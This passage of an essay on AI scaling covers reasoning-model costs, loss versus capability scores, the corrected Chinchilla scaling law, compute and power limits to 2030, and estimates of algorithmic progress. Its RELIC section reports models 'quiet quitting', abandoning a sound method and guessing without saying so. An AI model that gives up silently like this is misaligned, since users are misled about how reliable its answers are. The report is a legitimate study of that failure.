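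Users also paid more for each answer. Valmeekam and colleagues spent $42.12 per 100 block problems with o1-preview, about 65 times the $0.65 they spent with GPT-4o. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on a plain problem and 111 seconds on one disguised with random strings. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them in a fraction of a second each on a personal computer. On the ARC puzzles, o3 used about 330,000 tokens per puzzle in its cheaper setting and 57 million in its more expensive one.

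Some of these tasks already had a cheaper repair, in which a program checks the model's plan, returns any errors to the model and prompts it to try again. With such a checker, GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the calendar problems for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70. The same approach raised o1-preview's score from 23.6% to 98.2% on the long block problems, and from 10% to 65% on travel planning. But someone has to write a checker for each kind of task and keep it running. Reinforcement learning needs the checker only during training, and the model can then try to apply what it learned to problems without one.

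### The same loss, 22 points apart

Pretraining loss can be used to separate this repair from ordinary improvements in the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. The losses come from figures Pachocki published in November 2026, and Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), compares them with the scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

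Readers can easily mistake Anthropic's scores for Epoch AI's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), for example, repeats the 127 and the 149 as "capability scores" without attributing them. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In this case they agree fairly well, with Epoch AI giving o1 142.7 and o3 147.1.

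A difference of 0.002 in loss means that the typical probability given to the correct token differs by about 0.2%, which is negligible. The 22-point difference is large, because models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year on Epoch's public index. At that rate, 22 points would have taken more than three and a half years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o.

By contrast, OpenAI made GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging the pretrained model. Its loss was lower, about 0.876, and it scored 137. Better prediction therefore added something like 10 points over GPT-4o, and reasoning training added more than twice as much. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

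The comparison still does not isolate reinforcement learning. o3 writes far more tokens per answer than GPT-4o, so part of the 22 points comes from the extra computation it uses to answer. Other parts of the later training also changed, and equal loss does not prove that both models started from the same pretrained model. The benchmarks in such an index also lean towards problems with checkable answers, where this training helps most. The figures do show that a very large gain was possible without a better predictor.

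Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other training after the first stage, because its models' prediction loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The change in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is uncertain, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and may not have corrected for that.

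The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but only 6.5 from o1 to o3, even though the second step reportedly took ten times the training compute. Points may be harder to gain at some parts of the scale than at others, but this pattern is what one would expect if a fault had been repaired, since removing the fault brings a large gain and further work on the same problem brings less.

### Failures that lasted longer

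*RELIC*, a benchmark published by Petty, Hu and colleagues in July 2026, tests whether a model can decide if a made-up grammar can produce a given string of symbols. For example, a tiny grammar might say that a sentence S consists of A followed by B, that A can become "t43" and that B can become "t51". It can produce "t43 t51" but not "t51 t43". The benchmark's grammars have up to several hundred rules, and its strings have up to 50 symbols. A program generates the grammars at random, so a model has almost certainly never seen the one it is given.

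Most models did well on small grammars, but all fell nearly to chance on large ones. They also tended to write less reasoning as the problems got harder. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they saw models begin with a sound method, then abandon it and guess. The researchers call this "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no can't tell it has happened.

Some of this was unavoidable, because by the paper's estimate the number of written steps must grow at least as fast as the number of rules times the string's length to the power of 1.7. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, ignoring constant factors, that is nearly 390,000 steps. The usual textbook method uses the cube of the length instead, which gives 62.5 million. No model of the time could write that much in one answer, though a short program could do the work in moments. The low scores on the largest grammars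 are therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The guessing is more worrying, because a careful person would say that the problem was too long to do by hand.

Nezhurina and colleagues found failures on much smaller problems. For example, they asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four brothers and one sister. The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. Leading models often got this wrong, and their accuracy varied widely when the researchers changed only the numbers. Asking the models to reconsider did not reliably help. A model with the right method for one set of numbers should have it for all of them, so this variation is better evidence of a shallow method than a low average would be.

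Both sets of scores come from older models and don't describe those of late 2026. Petty and colleagues ran OpenAI's models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, in April and May 2025, more than a year before their paper appeared. Nezhurina and colleagues first reported the Alice results in June 2024, for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, before o1 existed.

Newer evidence shows that giving up early is not built into reasoning models, although it comes from planning rather than from recognising grammars. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more reasoning on the disguised planning tasks than on the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Plans of over 200 steps also seem to conflict with *The Deterministic Horizon*, in which models lost track of a changing state much sooner. Both results may be right, because a planner has some freedom to choose steps that are easy to follow, while in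 a tracking task every step is fixed. In that case, the fault has become rarer in planning but has not disappeared.

### Telling a patch from a repair

Sceptics can accept all of these scores and still object that developers are patching examples. On this view, when a failure becomes famous, developers add similar problems to the training data, and the next model passes while the underlying weakness remains. Reinforcement learning makes this easier to do at scale. A company that wants a better score on Blocksworld can generate a million block problems, check the answers automatically and train on them. The resulting model would solve new block problems, but it might be no better at planning anything else. Such patches would not be enough to support Slocum's claim, because reaching AGI that way would require a separate fix for every kind of work that people do.

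Since companies rarely reveal what they trained on, outsiders have to judge from behaviour. Disguising a problem is one of the better tests, because a patch made for one wording should lose most of its value under another. The table shows how much of each model's success survived the change from plain to disguised problems:

| Model | Problems | Solved plain | Solved disguised | Share that survived |
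|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small block problems | 206 | 26 | 13% |
| o1-preview | 600 small block problems | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | Competition tasks | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Competition tasks | 205 | 152 | 74% |

The gains look like a repair rather than the result of adding more block problems to the training data. Extra block problems should have raised the plain scores but left the surviving share low, whereas both rose in two different sets of problems. Performance also improved in several areas at once, including blocks, graph colouring, calendars, visual puzzles and competition mathematics. DeepSeek's results support the same conclusion, because R1-Zero's training material is roughly known and one general method produced the improvement.

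The repair was limited, though. In 2024 the same training that nearly solved small block problems barely helped with trips through several cities, and a sceptic could reasonably say that it had fixed short puzzles but not long, fiddly ones. Length is therefore worth testing separately from wording. So are problems with no solution, because a model that has learned what answers usually look like will produce one anyway. Petty and colleagues have released the program that generates their grammars, and a way to make harder wrong strings by slightly altering correct ones. Running it on current models, with and without the ability to write code, would show whether they now follow a sound method on long problems, or at least report when they stop following it.

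## How much more computing power is coming, and what does it buy?

Slocum expected repairs to be enough only together with a few orders of magnitude more compute. Whether that is realistic depends on how much a language model improves with more training compute, and on how much more compute developers can get.

To estimate the improvement, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

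*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

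Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size (*N*) against the amount of training text (*D*). The lowest loss comes from *N* = *G*(*C*/6)<sup>*a*</sup> and *D* = (*C*/6)<sup>*b*</sup>/*G*, where *a* = β/(α+β), *b* = α/(α+β) and *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)<sup>1/(α+β)</sup>. Since α and β are nearly equal, *a* and *b* are both close to a half. With 100 times the compute, the best plan is therefore to train a model about ten times larger on about ten times as much text.

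Developers had previously used most of their extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

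The advice was sound, but the published numbers were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points on a chart, and found that the formula did not fit them. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which bring the best ratio back to about 20. They give these predictions:

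| Training compute (FLOP) | Best model size (parameters) | Best amount of text (tokens) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 10.8 trillion | 155 trillion | 0.014 | 0.013 | 1.845 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.080 and the second by only 0.035. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rises by about 8% and then 4%. The uncorrected fit predicts larger reductions in loss, of 0.105 and 0.052.

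### What the formula leaves out

The formula predicts loss, not what a model can do, and a small reduction in loss can accompany a substantial gain in capability. It gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 and Chinchilla 1.974, and Chinchilla scored seven points higher on MMLU. The predicted reduction between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP is larger than that 0.026 difference. But the size of the gain can't be worked out from loss alone, since o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index with practically the same loss.

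The formula also describes one kind of model, the dense transformer that Hoffmann and colleagues used, which applies all its parameters to every token. Many newer models are sparse, so each token passes through only part of the network. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated in 2022 that replacing many remote workers might take a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Because the best amount of training text grows with the model, he expected the cost to rise with the square of the model's size, from $50 billion at 10 trillion parameters to $5 trillion at 100 trillion.

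Sparse models avoid much of that computation. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a leading model of 2026 has about 10 trillion parameters but uses only 1.3 trillion for each token, and that its pretraining took 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would need nearly seven times as many FLOP by the corrected formula. Sparsity is one of many algorithmic efficiency gains, which change *A*, *B* and the exponents.

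The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets of up to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and a run of 10<sup>28</sup> would be about 17,000 times larger than that. Besiroglu and colleagues give *E* a standard error of 0.03, which is almost as large as the predicted gain from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Newer formulas may extrapolate better. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), a revised formula cut the error on the most distant predictions from 9.82 to 1.57, though in another test the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32.

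### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used past models as a yardstick to get around the lack of a known link between loss and ability. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He then counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between them and asked when developers would add the same number again.

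| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Other changes | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

On his trend lines, compute and algorithms each added half an order of magnitude a year. Together they would add four orders of magnitude in four years, so his best guess of five required at least one of them to grow faster than its trend.

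The last row is what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use ability it already has. In 2024, models answered without thinking first, could barely use a computer, and could not work alone on anything for a day. He estimated that they could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of thought, equal to a few minutes of a person's time, while a project of several months would take millions. A study of the board game Hex had found that a program trained with one order of magnitude less compute could play equally well if it used 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, four orders of magnitude more thinking would help about as much as three orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. He thought a small amount of RL might be enough to make this possible, and concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly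 do the work of an AI researcher.

The compute part of the count has held up well. GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The largest run with a public estimate, in *Epoch AI*, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 1.4 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's. Nesov's estimate for 2026, which he links to Anthropic's Mythos 5, is 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which would raise the increase to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would give an increase of about 1.9 by December 2026. But Nesov worked from public clues about hardware, and the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute their runs use.

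Aschenbrenner also predicted that in 2027 a leading company would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) expects a single Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or one every 3.2 hours. To cut that to a minute, better algorithms would have to make training about 190 times faster. This is 2.3 orders of magnitude, slightly above Aschenbrenner's best guess of two for algorithms.

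The predictions about unhobbling came true early. OpenAI released o1-preview a few months after the essay, and models that think before answering, use computers and work for hours are now ordinary products.

Scale alone did not always help much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that its developer lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. The rivals were spending heavily on experiments to find good training methods before committing to very large runs.

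### Why reinforcement learning could grow so fast only once

Much of the progress since 2024 came from a part of training that started out very small. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1. Each tenfold increase in RL then has a very different effect on the total:

| RL | Pretraining plus RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

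DeepSeek's reasoning training took about 5% as many chip-hours as its pretraining. Making that stage 19 times larger would not quite have doubled the total, but a further 19-fold increase would have multiplied that new total by about ten. OpenAI was in a similar position, so o3 could reportedly use ten times the training compute of o1 only months later.

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, unless developers take compute away from pretraining. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts that growth at four to five times a year. RL had probably nearly caught up with pretraining by the time of Grok 4, in mid-2025. The catch-up therefore looks like a one-time jump, and people who extend the trend of 2024 and 2025 may be assuming that it will happen again.

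RL can still improve after that. Researchers may find ways to learn more from each attempt, and a better pretrained model succeeds more often, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. But a company can no longer multiply its RL compute by ten with little effect on its total spending.

### Patel's sceptic, three years later

In December 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that scaling would get this far. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the doubts as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, and that high-quality text would run out within a year. Training on that scale would take 100,000 times more data than existed, and the Skeptic argues that a few twofold improvements in efficiency could not close that gap.

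The arithmetic is correct. By the corrected formula, training with 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would require about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> tokens, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 4 trillion, a plausible figure for the good text then available. The Skeptic saw no way to fill the gap except self-play or synthetic data (text that models generate for training). A new architecture would have to improve learning by more than the change from LSTMs to transformers had.

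The weak premise was the figure of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, an estimate of the training compute developers would need to scale a 2023 model until its paper-length output was indistinguishable from a person's. A model can do useful research without being able to imitate a person that well. By late 2026 models were producing original mathematics, probably after training runs tens of millions of times smaller than 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

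Two of the Skeptic's other premises have also failed:

- The Skeptic said nobody had shown that RL could increase a model's underlying abilities, as opposed to bringing out what was already there. People still argue about where one ends and the other begins, but RL has produced very large gains on problems that the earlier models could not solve. The Believer had predicted this, expecting training to turn one success in 100 attempts into ten, then 90, and then to move on to harder problems.
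- The Skeptic pointed to poor results on long tasks. GPT-4 could fix only 1.7% of the software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, and Claude 2 fixed 4.8%. Models now complete many software tasks that take skilled people hours.

The premise about data got the timing wrong, but the supply of data is still a concern. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and that removing duplicates from a large public copy of the web left about 30 trillion. Repeating text helps for a while, but in research he cited, the benefit had almost vanished after 16 repetitions.

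The Skeptic's complaint about learning efficiency also still holds. These models are trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading and listening, and the Skeptic took their mediocre reasoning as a sign that they were not generalising. Their reasoning is much better now, but they still need far more text than any person does. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

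### What could stop the growth before 2030

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Epoch AI*. In August 2024 the group asked how long such growth could last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, which is 10,000 times GPT-4. It estimated each limit separately:

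| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Latency limits training because the steps must run one after another, and each takes some minimum time. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less.

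Electrical power is the constraint most likely to limit training runs first. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip and its supporting equipment needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times longer. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts. That is over a quarter of the average power draw of all US data centres in 2024.

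Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. Planned sites would raise the record to 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, so if the chips do useful work 40% of the time, a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million could complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Nesov independently expects pretraining runs of about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 2028.

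The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs has. *Epoch AI* reports that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Runs can outpace supply for a time by lasting longer, using lower precision or taking a larger share of the world's chips, but each of these has a limit. Companies are unlikely to let runs last over a year, because better methods would overtake them, and Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would give them a one-time increase of three to five times.

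Money may run short too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it past $2.5 trillion a year, so the growth has to slow well before 2030 unless revenue rises enormously. Capital spending at the five largest cloud companies was also on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Once it does, they have to borrow or use savings.

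The two sets of estimates disagree about data. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, counting repeated text, images, audio and video. A dense model trained with 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need about 670 trillion, which is within that range. Nesov assumes very sparse models, which do best with much more text per active parameter. His figures imply that the ideal amount for such a model in 2031 would be about 3 quadrillion tokens, 15 times the roughly 200 trillion different tokens available. In 2028 the ideal amount would be 4.5 times what was available. He expects developers to compromise in 2031 by repeating the text about four times and making the model about four times larger than ideal. This wastes some compute, but much less than the Skeptic's 100,000-fold gap would have.

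In September 2025, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, again concluded that scaling would probably continue through 2030. The full text, *AI in 2030*, lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. AI systems that automate much of AI research could speed up growth instead.

### How far that leads, and what comes after

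Starting from Nesov's 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for 2026, the different assumptions lead to these totals in 2030:

| Assumption | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Further OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth a year continues | 8 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.2 |
| Nesov's path from 2028 to 2031 | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.9 |
| Runs grow only as fast as new chip capacity | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.6 |

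It is therefore reasonable to expect about two more orders of magnitude of raw compute by 2030, and three would be surprising. Algorithmic gains add to that. If Slocum's "few OOMs" meant three beyond GPT-4, the training run would take 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and could happen around 2028. Five would mean 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which is not achievable this decade without better algorithms.

According to the corrected formula, increasing compute from GPT-4's level to 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP reduced loss by 0.044, and increasing it further to 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> would reduce loss by another 0.024. Extra compute alone should thus improve prediction roughly half as much by 2030 as it has since GPT-4. Nesov expects the 2028 model to surpass Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gain from 2028 to 2031 to be about two-thirds as large. Both forecasts assume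 that the method stays roughly the same.

After that, growth in compute should slow sharply. Aschenbrenner argued that this decade's pace depends on one-time changes. Companies went from spending millions of dollars on a training run to spending billions, and chip designers switched from general-purpose processors to ones built for AI. Once spending reaches a noticeable share of the world economy, it can grow only about as fast as the economy does. Even in their best years, ordinary chip improvements brought 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, and at that pace another tenfold increase would take seven to ten years. Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI will probably arrive by the early 2030s or else may be a long way off.

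## How much progress comes from small changes to the training method?

Computing power will probably grow only about 100-fold by 2030, so Slocum's argument also depends on many small improvements to the training method. Published estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

### How to measure a better method

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the efficiency gain from a new method as a function *f*(*C*). If the old method uses *C* operations, the new one does as well with *C*/*f*(*C*). A method that needs a third of the operations has a gain of three. Most earlier work treated *f* as a constant, so a method with a threefold gain on a small model would have the same gain on a large one.

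Researchers usually measure this by comparing models that others have already published, and seldom retrain old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predict standard collections of text. It uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and assumes that parameters and training text each become more useful at a steady rate. A model in year *Y* with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text then performs like a model in the starting year *Y*<sub>0</sub> with *N*e<sup>*p*(*Y*−*Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> parameters and *D*e<sup>*q*(*Y*−*Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> tokens. Since compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, better methods raise effective compute at the rate *p* + *q*.

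Their preferred fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Growth in compute contributed even more to progress over the period.

The fit also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

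### Reports of tenfold a year

Newer estimates are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark scores in the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in different units. It assumes that a model's score equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the model's training compute, *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the method. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in four sizes with one recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which raises scores as much as multiplying training compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

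These estimates all depend on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold gain a year, while the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold gain. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. The weighted average of its trend lines is 60-fold a year and the median is 16-fold, but the post's final estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Each line passes through only a few models, which can make the trend unreliable. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would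 give a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million-fold, a year.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% as much training compute. The gain looks so large partly because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

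In February 2026, Ho's own best guess was about tenfold a year for all of training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also reports tenfold a year, but for effective compute, which includes cheaper hardware and higher spending as well as better algorithms. It multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down.

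Several other sources give lower figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates a twofold to sixfold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling cost of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such agreement as confirmation, because some of these figures are for training a model and others for using it. A gain of several-fold a year is plausible, but tenfold is an informed guess.

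GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if training efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later method would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe, given that the two networks have fairly similar designs. He suggests that better data explains part of the measured gain, and that part of it appears only when developers train with more compute.

### How much comes from better data

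Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues for the claim in its title mostly from experience. Patel and Han (2026) tested that claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe (a network design with its training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, built from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered selection from the web.

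They then trained models on combinations of the two with budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, looking each time for the best balance between model size and amount of text. At one of these budgets they trained all 49 combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models that had learned from different text.

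At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for the same score 12.0-fold over the six years (1.51-fold a year), and the newer recipe cut it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). When Patel and Han changed both at once, the compute needed fell about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year). That is not much more than with the newer data alone, and much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

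These results probably understate what network design has contributed at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that many design changes keep very large training runs stable or make them fit in memory, which hardly matters at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm when there was enough compute to learn from all the data.

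Some of the apparent gain from better data may come from using text better. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while people who reproduce it today go through a larger collection once. Gundlach estimates that improving the quality of the text without changing the amount gives a gain of roughly 2-fold to 4-fold.

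Slocum was mainly thinking of network design and training rewards. Better data could count as another modest change, but it isn't especially cheap, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. The gains are also limited, because most of the newer datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and developers can't keep improving their selection from a fixed stock indefinitely.

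### Why some gains appear only at large scale

To find out what the better methods of 2012 to 2023 had contributed, Gundlach and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of calculation, instead of after it | 1.87 |
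| Adjusting the parameters with the AdamW rule instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions with rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler way to rescale, RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | less than 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overlap. When the researchers reversed four changes together to approximate an early transformer, the changes' separate effects implied a 3.55-fold difference, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than a Model T did because the other parts no longer match the engine. Such a test would exaggerate how much the engine alone had improved.

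The change from LSTMs to transformers behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. Above a floor of 1.9 that no model can get below, the LSTM's loss is 39.7*C*<sup>−0.067</sup> and the transformer's is 86.2*C*<sup>−0.093</sup>. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. The published curves give roughly these values:

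| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 26 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 94 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 340 |

Every row uses the same method with a different amount of compute. The method is a scale-dependent improvement, an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to balance model size and the amount of training text is another. Gundlach and colleagues put its value at 3.7-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for 2023, but they used the original Chinchilla numbers. The corrected numbers give about 2.4-fold.

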